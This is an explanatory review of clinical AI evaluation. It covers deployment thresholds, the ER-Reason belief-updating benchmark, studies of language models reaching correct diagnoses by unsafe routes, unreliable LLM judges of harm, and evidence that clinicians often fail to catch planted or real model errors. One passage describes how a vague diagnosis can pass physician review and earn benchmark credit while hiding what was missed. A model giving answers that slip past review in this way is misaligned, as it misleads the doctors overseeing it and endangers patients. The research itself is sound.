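A hospital finally has to decide whether to switch a tool on, often without knowing if it will help there. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, gives a rule for tools that help in some settings and do harm in others. Let p be the chance that the tool helps in a given hospital, b the benefit if it does, h the harm if it doesn't, and k the cost of running it, all in the same units. Using the tool is worthwhile on average if

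p × b − (1 − p) × h − k > 0, which means p > (h + k) / (b + h)

For example, the average gain and loss from the correction to clinical search software in the first section were almost equal, at 0.0757 and 0.0766 on a measure of how high the right document ranked, and the running cost was negligible. The hospital should therefore use the correction if it has at least an even chance of helping.

That 50% threshold assumes that a gain in search quality matters as much as an equal loss. Mikkelsen shows that the threshold rises to 80% if benefit counts for a quarter as much as harm, and falls to 20% if it counts for four times as much. In diagnosis, the imbalance could be far greater. If a tool's benefit were one avoided scan and its harm were one missed heart attack, and the missed heart attack were 100 times as serious, the hospital would need to be 99% sure the tool would help.

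The rule also needs a value for p, which the published literature didn't supply. Mikkelsen examined descriptions of 55 clinical search systems and found that nobody had tested any of them with the correction. The value couldn't be inferred from a system's name, because the same model could gain or lose depending on the hospital's setup and the length of its documents. The practical advice is to measure the effect locally.

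A small local test can be worse than none. When Mikkelsen repeatedly drew samples of 10 documents from hospital records, including ER-Reason's emergency notes, harmful configurations passed the test about two-thirds of the time. With 75 documents, they passed about 3% of the time. The samples came from only two sets of 100 documents, so 75 might not be enough elsewhere.

A diagnostic model can both help and harm a hospital, catching more pneumonia while missing more sepsis, so the assumption that a tool does only one or the other is the weakest one for diagnosis. An average benefit across all patients could hide the missed sepsis, just as average accuracy does. A hospital would have to apply the rule to each dangerous condition separately, and 75 records would be far too few. To rule out a 10% miss rate for aortic dissection, it would need about 30 dissections without a miss, which would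 take the records of about 30,000 visits at one dissection per 1,000 visits.

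## Can a model reach the right diagnosis by an unsafe route?

Suppose a model were given Baker's record as it was updated over his two visits. After his first normal troponin test, the model recommended sending him home. When the ambulance brought him back, it correctly diagnosed a heart attack. A benchmark that scored only the final answer would mark the model correct, even though Baker was already having the heart attack when it recommended sending him home.

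To catch such errors, researchers have to score a model at several points in the same case. ER-Reason (Molina and colleagues) does this for a model's confidence in each possible diagnosis, and *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does it for the tests, treatments and discharges a model recommends.

### Scoring a change of belief

In a script concordance test, the examinee rates how much a new finding should raise or lower belief in a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The answer key comes from experts who scored the same findings. The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Baker's first troponin result should have made a heart attack only slightly less likely, because the sample was taken too early, so a model that scored it −2 would be making the same mistake as his doctor.

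Molina and colleagues built 194 cases from ER-Reason's emergency notes. An emergency physician wrote each case, with three to five possible diagnoses and one new piece of evidence for each diagnosis. At every step, the model scores how the new evidence affects the diagnosis it is paired with, then ranks all the diagnoses again. After the last step, it names a final diagnosis. Two other emergency physicians independently scored all 787 steps, and a third settled their disagreements.

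The benchmark compares the model's scores with the physicians' by a weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large mismatches more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = |i − j| / 4

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of times the physicians gave score i and the model gave score j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The weight w is the penalty for each mismatch. It is 0.25 for answering +1 instead of +2, and 1 for answering −2 instead of +2.

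Suppose two models score how four findings, from different patients, affect the likelihood of a heart attack.

| Finding | Physicians | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second troponin result is raised | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Pain spreads to the left arm | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Nitroglycerin relieves the pain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two well-timed troponin results are normal | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Exact agreement | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
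| Weighted kappa | | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Models E and F each made one mistake, but Model F's was worse because it treated strong evidence of a heart attack as evidence against one. Model E's average penalty is 0.0625, compared with 0.375 if the same scores were paired at random, so its kappa is 1 − 0.0625/0.375 = 0.83. Model F's average penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.4375 for random pairing, so its kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.4375 = 0.43.

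The eight models that Molina and colleagues tested had kappas between 0.54 and 0.69 without help. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a kappa of 0.68 and chose the right final diagnosis in 136 of 194 cases (70.1%). That is far above its 39.91% on the main diagnosis task, but here it only had to choose from a short list.

It's hard to say how good a kappa of 0.68 is, because the two physicians gave the same score only 52.6% of the time and the paper doesn't report a weighted kappa between them. Their final rankings are easier to compare with the model's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.766 between the two physicians and 0.627 between GPT-5.2 Thinking and the agreed answer. The model therefore probably reasoned less like an emergency physician than another emergency physician would. However, this measure gives a swap at the top of the list, which changes the diagnosis,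 the same weight as a swap at the bottom, which may change nothing.

### Did the physicians' notes give away the answer?

In a second experiment, the models also received a physician's one-sentence rationale for each step. Given all the rationales up to the last step, GPT-5.2 Thinking chose the right final diagnosis in 88.1% of cases, 35 more than before. Molina and colleagues suggest that the models have the medical knowledge they need but do not organize and update their beliefs well.

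The rationales may have helped more directly than that, by giving the model part of the answer. One printed example includes the medical fact that pulmonary embolism doesn't typically make the abdomen tender, but also the conclusion that it is therefore the least likely diagnosis. By the last step, the model has a rationale for every diagnosis on the list, so it could choose the one the physician favoured without weighing the evidence. Molina and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may work partly by directing attention to the most relevant diagnosis.

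The rankings are also what we would expect if the rationales revealed much of the answer key. When GPT-5.2 Thinking was given all the rationales, its correlation with the agreed answer rose to 0.841, higher than the physicians' correlation with each other. That comparison favors the model, because an agreed answer is easier to match than one colleague's. Researchers could check whether the rationales revealed the answers by giving a model the rationales without the patient's details, or by removing the verdicts and keeping the medical facts.

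Molina and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as evidence accumulates, probably because early mistakes carry over into later rankings. GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the right diagnosis first in 73.7% of cases after the first piece of evidence and 69.2% after the fifth. But the first figure covers all 194 cases, while the second covers only the 78 that have a fifth piece of evidence. These longer cases have more diagnoses to choose from, so they would be harder even for a model that made no early mistakes.

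The first three steps give a fairer comparison because they cover almost the same cases.

| Model | After step 1 (194 cases) | After step 3 (193 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 73.7% | 70.5% |
| o4-mini | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| Phi-4 | 68.0% | 54.4% |

Phi-4, a small model, clearly got worse as it learned more about the patients. GPT-5.2 Thinking lost about seven cases, and o4-mini hardly changed.

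Seven of the eight models did worse when they saw all the evidence at once than when they saw it step by step. GPT-5.2 Thinking fell from 70.1% to 61.9%. The instructions may explain some of this, since the all-at-once version allowed only the name of a diagnosis, while the stepwise version had the model write a short reason and a new ranking at each step. Even so, the results don't support the idea that working step by step holds these models back, as it would if early mistakes caused most of their wrong diagnoses.

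### Good at the end, weaker at the start

An earlier test found that models were worse at revising a judgment when given new information than at answering exam questions. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), Liam McCoy and his colleagues gave four models 750 script concordance questions, which test how new information changes a clinical judgment. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 63.6%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

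Those models are long out of date, but one of their tendencies is worth checking for in any new model. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, report that a later version of the study found that models answered +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely. A model with this tendency could drop a dangerous diagnosis after one reassuring result.

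Newer models differ in how often they revise their beliefs. In ER-Reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking made 737 changes of belief and GPT-5.2 Thinking made 323. Molina and colleagues also checked whether each change matched the model's own ranking, and plain GPT-5.2 was consistent every time. But a consistent change can still be wrong. Model F would pass the same check if it moved "heart attack" down its list after seeing the raised troponin.

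*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases that unfold from the first complaint to treatment. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing the possible diagnoses early on (the differential diagnosis), where they often failed more than 80% of the questions.

That failure rate sounds worse than it is, because an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no wrong one. Suppose a question has 15 options and a model judges each of them correctly 90% of the time. It would get the whole question right only about 21% of the time:

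0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

Final diagnoses scored about 21 percentage points higher than differentials on a measure that evidently gave partial credit. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better in normal use. The gap is still worrying for an emergency department, where the early list of possible diagnoses determines which tests the patient gets. In the teaching cases, the model received the next results whatever it had answered, so one that left a heart attack off its list would still be given the troponin result.

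A model's written explanation also doesn't establish how it reached its answer. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the reasoning a model expresses from the process that produced its answer. They found only one clinical study that tested the link between the two by experiment, and it used multiple-choice questions. A model might write that it is discharging Allen because his second troponin was normal, but still discharge him if the result were raised. Rerunning the case with a raised result would test this. Another approach is to ignore the explanation and judge what the model would have done to the patient.

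### Replaying a hospital stay

Chen and colleagues took the second approach with 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from the MIMIC-IV database, and 108 teaching cases in several specialties from the ASCENT benchmark.

The researchers replayed each case in stages. For the hospital patients, a stage was usually a day with new results. The model saw only what was known by then and its own earlier decisions, and the researchers withheld the doctors' opinions and plans. At each stage it had to list possible diagnoses, order tests, choose treatments and say where the patient should go. At the last stage it also gave a final diagnosis.

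Raters scored every decision for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The scores are separate because an unjustified blood test may do no harm, while a defensible treatment can still be risky. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if any part of it, or anything it left out, could credibly cause moderate or severe harm.

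The main result is the share of correctly diagnosed runs that included such a decision before the final stage:

unsafe-route share = runs with an acceptable final diagnosis and at least one unsafe decision / all runs with an acceptable final diagnosis

A language model first rated all 1,289 runs. Three clinically trained raters then independently scored each decision in a sample of 300 runs, and one of three senior physicians settled any wide disagreements. The published rates come from these human ratings, weighted to represent the full set of runs.

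In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2% of the runs with an acceptable final diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision (95% confidence interval 43% to 67%). Severe potential harm appeared in 11.3% of them. The share with a potentially unsafe decision was 76.2% for the MIMIC-IV patients and 39.6% for the teaching cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the hospital cases, but 35.2% of those runs included an unsafe decision. It therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without an unsafe decision in about 59% of all its runs. This estimate is less certain than the one for all models combined, because Chen and colleagues grouped runs by the ratings a language model had given them and assumed that physicians would judge the runs in a group alike, whichever model had produced them.

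The models also ranked differently on accuracy than on safety. The table shows the language model's own ratings for the hospital cases, which exaggerate the harm but cover every run.

| Model | Acceptable final diagnosis | Unsafe decision among those runs | Severe potential harm among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8% | 43.3% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.4% | 91.4% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.7% | 73.0% | 20.3% |
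| MedGemma-27B | 76.0% | 90.4% | 45.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 54.7% | 100.0% | 78.8% |

A hospital choosing between Gemma and DeepSeek by their final diagnoses alone would pick Gemma, even though Gemma was more than twice as likely to make a decision along the way that could cause severe harm. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the others on both measures, so these results aren't evidence that unsafe routes are unavoidable in language models.

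### How can the diagnosis survive the mistakes?

The most common failure that physicians identified in the hospital cases was not recommending an urgent action, which accounted for 42.0% of failures. Premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early, accounted for 15.0%. Wu and colleagues found that most severe errors in specialist consultations were also omissions. Jiang and colleagues found that, in five difficult scenarios, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most safety-critical ones.

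In this kind of replay, a model's omission often can't spoil the final diagnosis, because the hospital's doctors had already done what the model left out. If a model did not order Baker's repeat troponin on his second visit, the result would still appear at the next stage, and the model could use it to diagnose his heart attack correctly. If the model were managing his care alone, the same omission could leave his heart attack undiagnosed and untreated. The 91.6% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would reach the right diagnosis without doctors.

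The admission note also made diagnosis easier in 79 of the 96 hospital cases, because it included the diagnosis from the patient's outpatient referral. Half of the patients had long-standing coronary artery disease, which a model could often name on the first day, but deciding what to do about it was harder.

Chen and colleagues also ran the hospital cases with all the results available from the start, while still asking the models what to do at each stage. The five models in the table gave acceptable final diagnoses in 77.8% of runs, about the same as before (77.4%). But the language model flagged an unacceptable earlier decision in 88.7% of runs, up from 55.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 7.3% to 65.6%.

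The models had begun to rely on results that did not yet exist, and did so explicitly in about half of their earlier decisions. The two Gemma-based models ordered fewer tests on admission and started more treatments, as if the diagnosis were already confirmed.

### More decisions, more chances to fail

A long hospital stay gives a model more opportunities to make an unsafe decision, and a single unsafe decision puts the whole run in the unsafe group. This seems to explain most of the difference between the three sets of cases. The table includes only the three models that ran on all three sets, and compares their results with those expected if each decision had an independent 25% chance of being unsafe, a figure chosen to fit the results.

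| Cases | Decisions before the final stage, per case | Unsafe-route share | Share expected at 25% per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCENT teaching cases | 1.67 | 39.6% | 38% |
| Chinese hospital | 3.76 | 63.6% | 66% |
| MIMIC-IV | 4.76 | 76.2% | 75% |

The fit is close for such a crude assumption. The MIMIC-IV records contained more decisions, so those patients may not have been harder to treat safely. The rate per decision is therefore better for comparing hospitals or studies, while the rate per stay is closer to what a patient experiences.

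Unsafe decisions were common even early in a stay, so the length of the stay doesn't fully explain them. In the Chinese hospital's cases, 40.5% of the correctly diagnosed runs included an unsafe decision within the first two stages. The share of decisions that were unsafe rose only a little during the stay, from 23% at admission to 29% at the last stage before discharge.

These results don't show how often models reach the right diagnosis by an unsafe route in emergency departments. Nearly two-thirds of the cases were cardiology inpatients, and the MIMIC-IV sample left out anyone who died or needed intensive care. Unlike Allen and Baker, no patient in either hospital group went home from the emergency department. The stages were also too long to capture emergency decisions. The crucial test at Baker's first visit was due within three hours, while a hospital stage usually covered a day.

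### Who decides what is harmful?

No patient received the models' advice, so clinicians had to judge what harm it could have caused, and they agreed little. In a pilot study, ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions. Their agreement on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm had a kappa of 0.16, barely better than chance. In the main study, the three raters of each decision also agreed less about harm than about validity or the final diagnosis.

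Disagreement matters more when a single unsafe decision condemns a whole run. If raters wrongly flagged 10% of safe decisions, about a third of perfectly safe runs with four decisions would end up in the unsafe group:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

Taking the middle of three ratings removes only some of these false alarms, and raters also miss real dangers, so the 55.2% could be too high or too low.

The raters also knew each patient's final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues otherwise gave them only the evidence available at each stage, and told the language model not to penalize a missed diagnosis before the evidence supported it. But hindsight bias is hard to remove with instructions. If Allen's doctor had sent him home after one troponin test, the decision would have been as risky as Baker's discharge, but raters who knew that Allen's pain turned out not to be serious might still have judged it more leniently.

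The language model was a poor substitute for the clinicians. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the human ratings. The clinicians gave a lower danger rating to 71% of the decisions that the model rated severely dangerous. The model agreed with the clinicians more on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (kappa 0.54) than on whether a decision was unsafe (kappa 0.21).

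Some of that gap reflects disagreement among the clinicians, since no judge can closely match a standard this uncertain. But random disagreement wouldn't make the language model flag twice as many decisions. The results also depend on which model is the judge. On one set of correctly diagnosed runs, the main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, found an unsafe decision in 98.0%, while GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 74.5%.

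LLM judges are therefore much more useful for deciding whether two diagnoses match than for measuring danger. A safety benchmark that relies on one could give a harm rate twice the true one, and a different judge might change the result again. Having clinicians rate a random sample, as Chen and colleagues did, makes it possible to correct the average and costs far less than having them rate everything.

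### Doctors take unsafe routes too

Chen and colleagues tested whether feedback could return a model to a safe course of action after an error, but they did not rate the treating doctors' decisions. Their study therefore can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's route was more dangerous than ordinary care.

Older research suggests that doctors often reach a good outcome despite faulty reasoning. *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) had experienced internists review the records of 247 breathless patients in five Dutch hospitals. The reviewers found at least one fault in the diagnostic process in 66% of cases, a diagnostic error in 13.8% and harm to the patient in 11.3%. At least two-thirds of the patients whose diagnostic process was faulty had neither a diagnostic error nor harm.

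In one case, a doctor did not order a blood test that helps rule out a clot in the lungs, although the patient's symptoms called for it. The doctor explained that another diagnosis had seemed most likely. Raters in the newer study would probably call that premature closure.

The 66% can't be compared with the models' 55.2%, because the Dutch reviewers deliberately counted even small faults, whether or not they could have caused serious harm. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a fault. In *Guessing right* (2019), a study of medical students working through simulated cases, only 7% of correct diagnoses came from a faulty process.

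The Dutch study gives a reason to score how a diagnosis was reached as well as whether it was right. Patients whose doctors made more faults were more likely to suffer a diagnostic error or harm, even though most individual faults caused no harm. A hospital could test whether a model reaches diagnoses more safely than the hospital's own doctors by mixing both sets of decisions and having the same clinicians rate them all without knowing who made them.

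## Does clinician oversight catch the model's errors?

Doctors reject some of a model's bad advice, but the evidence gives limited support for relying on them to stop its mistakes. In most hospitals a doctor would read a model's recommendation before anyone acted on it, and people who favour using imperfect models often rely on this check. In experiments, though, many doctors gave up correct answers of their own, and in a network of Kenyan clinics more than half of a model's harmful recommendations ended up at least partly in the patient's record.

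### What it takes to stop an error

Suppose a model had recommended discharging Baker after his first normal troponin test. His doctor would first have to notice that something was wrong, which is hard when the normal result and Baker's improvement both fit the advice. The doctor would then need time to check, and information that didn't come from the model, such as when the pain began. The doctor would also have to know to repeat the test, and be free to keep Baker in a full department against the model's recommendation.

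If any one of these conditions fails, Baker goes home. If each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the doctor would stop only about two-thirds of such errors:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The conditions tend to fail together, because a crowded department leaves doctors less time to check the model's output and fewer beds for patients they want to keep.

### Doctors with a model at hand

The first randomized trials measured whether doctors score better with a model, not whether they catch its errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the doctors with access to it often gave worse answers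 than it could have provided.

A second trial led by Goh, published in 2025, tested decisions about how to manage patients. According to NEJM Clinician, 92 physicians worked through five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 scored significantly higher. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, points out that they also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

A later trial also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but changed how doctors worked with it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians, nearly all internists, the cases from the 2024 trial. Their system analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, marked disagreements and criticized each suggestion. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first, 82% when they answered before seeing it,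 and 75% with ordinary resources. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the model's analysis, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. Although the average rose, these doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the model, compared with 52 in which they rose.

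Newer trials have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the tool and 65% without it. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use, in which 82 physicians diagnosed three cases of rheumatic disease. Those with the tool did no better, diagnosing correctly 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without it.

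Physicians using Prof. Valmed were right in 33.3% of cases, the same as the tool alone, but their average confidence was 57%. The matching accuracy may be a coincidence, but the researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance, and the physicians took 94 seconds per case instead of 206, so they probably weren't checking much. Still, they had been right in only 22% of cases before they consulted the tool, so relying on it helped them.

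Higher scores in such trials don't show that doctors can catch errors, because doctors can also score higher by copying an accurate model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a doctor who copied every one of the model's answers would have scored about 87%, more than the average doctor in either group.

### Planting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people follow them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 test of this kind with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's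 suggestions. For half of the physicians, the suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted loss (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
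| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These losses are averages over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the share of correct first diagnoses fell by roughly 29 to 37 points in the cases with wrong advice.

The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the loss combines the harm from a bad suggestion with the absence of a good one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study that helps separate the two effects. In that study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below their unaided level.

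Experience only partly protects doctors from a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The result is relevant to emergency departments where a junior doctor reviews the model's advice at night.

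Both experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real tool. Frequent errors might have made the doctors suspicious, and they might be less watchful with a model that was nearly always right. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors might catch a smaller share of them.

Doctors do better in some real settings where they can check the evidence themselves. In a study cited by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians could check the ECG tracing when a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases still led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners.

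### When the evidence looks good

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing doctors the sources behind an answer makes it easier to check. The study used CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could revise their own answers.

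Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they followed CORA depended strongly on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

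It was reasonable for the physicians to consider whether a citation supported CORA's answer, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them judged that it did and 66% of the time otherwise. But this didn't help them reject wrong answers that came with a seemingly supportive citation. The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged what counted as support, so some may have seen support in a citation because the answer had already persuaded them. A trial that randomly attached convincing citations to wrong answers would show how much of the effect comes from the citations.

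Explanations don't reliably help clinicians catch the model's errors either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Time pressure may make the errors caused by AI advice larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used an AI tool to help estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. The tool's advice led them to move their estimate across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. The wrong changes made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. The study tested an image-analysis tool, not a language model, so it is only weak evidence about emergency doctors.

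### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

Chen and colleagues support their warning about human oversight by citing *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In that study of real consultations, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reached the final clinical record. The setting was quite different from an American emergency department.

Penda Health runs 16 urgent and primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the patients are seen by clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Between July and September 2024, these clinicians could press a button in the record system to send their notes to GPT-4o and receive advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. They did so in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. A panel of Kenyan physicians then reviewed 1,469 randomly selected visits in which the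 clinician had asked for the most detailed kind of advice.

| | Visits | Share of the 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Potentially harmful advice from the model | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice fully or partly in the final record | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes fully or partly reduced after the advice | 118 | 8.0% |

The 115 visits therefore include only those in which the model gave harmful advice. The reviewers rated the concern as major in 37 visits and minor in 78. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, and they did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

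Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of this gap may come from a reluctance to revise a plan, since clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. When the researchers rechecked the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who left such a plan alone would seem to have followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. One reviewer also contributed 10 of the 37 major cases.

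Because of that reluctance, clinicians continued with a risky plan in 362 visits despite helpful guidance from the model. That is more than five times the number of visits in which harmful advice reached the record. The clinics had no comparison group, and GPT-4o is long out of date. The 58% can't be used to predict how often an emergency physician would accept a current model's errors, but it does show that clinicians don't always correct a model's errors, even when they make the final decision.

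### Approving "abdominal pain"

The Kenyan reviewers also criticized a response about a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen because it didn't mention a pregnancy test. Appendicitis could cause that pain, but so could an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding.

Suppose a model gave the patient's diagnosis as "abdominal pain, unspecified", in the format ER-Reason requires, and a doctor had to approve it. The doctor could only agree, because the patient does have abdominal pain. The label doesn't conflict with her notes, so it wouldn't prompt the doctor to look for an error, and it doesn't show that the test is missing. "Appendicitis" would be a riskier answer but easier to challenge, because a doctor who doubted it would ask what else could cause the pain and might think of pregnancy.

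A vague answer can thus pass a human review for the same reason it earns credit on a benchmark. Vague answers would also distort a hospital's own figures if managers judged the model by how often doctors overrode it. Every approval of "abdominal pain" would count as a success, even when the doctor learned nothing about what the model had missed.

Citations would not help, since any textbook would support "abdominal pain" as a description of this patient. The model would do better to write that the cause is unknown, that nobody has excluded an ectopic pregnancy, and that she needs a pregnancy test before she goes home. A doctor could check those statements against her record in seconds. It is still unclear how often doctors supply what a vague answer leaves out. A trial could measure this by planting vague answers, as Qazi and colleagues did with errors.

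### Telling the model that it is wrong

A doctor who does spot a mistake may send it back to the model, particularly if the model will keep managing the case. Chen and colleagues tested how the model responds to different kinds of feedback. For 150 first errors from their replayed patient cases, they reran the next two stages from the same point, changing only the feedback. In one version, the model received only a notice that its decision had not been accepted and an instruction to reconsider. In another, it received a correction that explained the problem, the right action and the medical reason. Clinicians rated the results without knowing which feedback the model had received.

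| | Bare rejection | Correction with clinical content |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and the next decision defensible | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The content of the correction made the difference, since the same correction in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of the errors. If a doctor only clicked "reject" on Baker's discharge, the model would have no information about whether the error was in the diagnosis, the missing test or the destination, and it would often make the same mistake again.

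New problems were nevertheless more common after corrections, though few of the corrections were risky in themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that models kept following a correction after the evidence had changed. For example, a doctor might write that Baker should stay for a second troponin test because the first was done too early. If the second result was raised, the model might still recommend observation when Baker needed treatment.

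The last row leaves out the original error, which persisted in about 75% of cases after a bare rejection and 26% after a correction, so the 30.2% doesn't mean that a bare rejection is safer. The difference in new problems is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points, and clinicians in this study agreed poorly about harm. But even after a correction, only 39.6% of cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible next decision and no new danger within two stages.

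These figures describe how models respond to doctors and don't measure how well doctors review the models. In every corrected case, the model received the right action and the reason for it. An emergency doctor would first have to find the error, then check the model again each time a new result arrived.

### Who should answer first?

Assessing the patient before seeing the model's answer can protect a doctor's judgement. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI advice when they saw it before forming their own view. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) used the doctor-first order in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*. They showed 50 physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, asked them about triage, risk and treatment, and let them reconsider after reading GPT-4's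 advice.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. This seems to favor showing the answer first, but the trial planted no errors in the model's answers, and deferring to a model raises scores when the model is usually right. A hospital that chose the model-first order for its higher average score might have more deaths in cases where the model was wrong.

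If the doctor goes first, their diagnoses can also bias the model's. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the model was given them, and 3% of the time when it was not. They had instructed the model to analyse the case independently. If Baker's doctor had entered acid reflux, a strained muscle and anxiety, the model might have repeated them instead of suggesting a heart attack. A hospital could avoid this by having the model analyse the notes before it receives the doctor's diagnoses, and showing the doctor its list only after they have entered their own.

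### Flagging disagreements

A tool can also alert the doctor only when its assessment differs from theirs. Penda Health later worked with OpenAI on a version of its tool that checks the clinician's work and flags possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this version in live consultations. The design helps clinicians notice errors, but they still have to act on the alerts.

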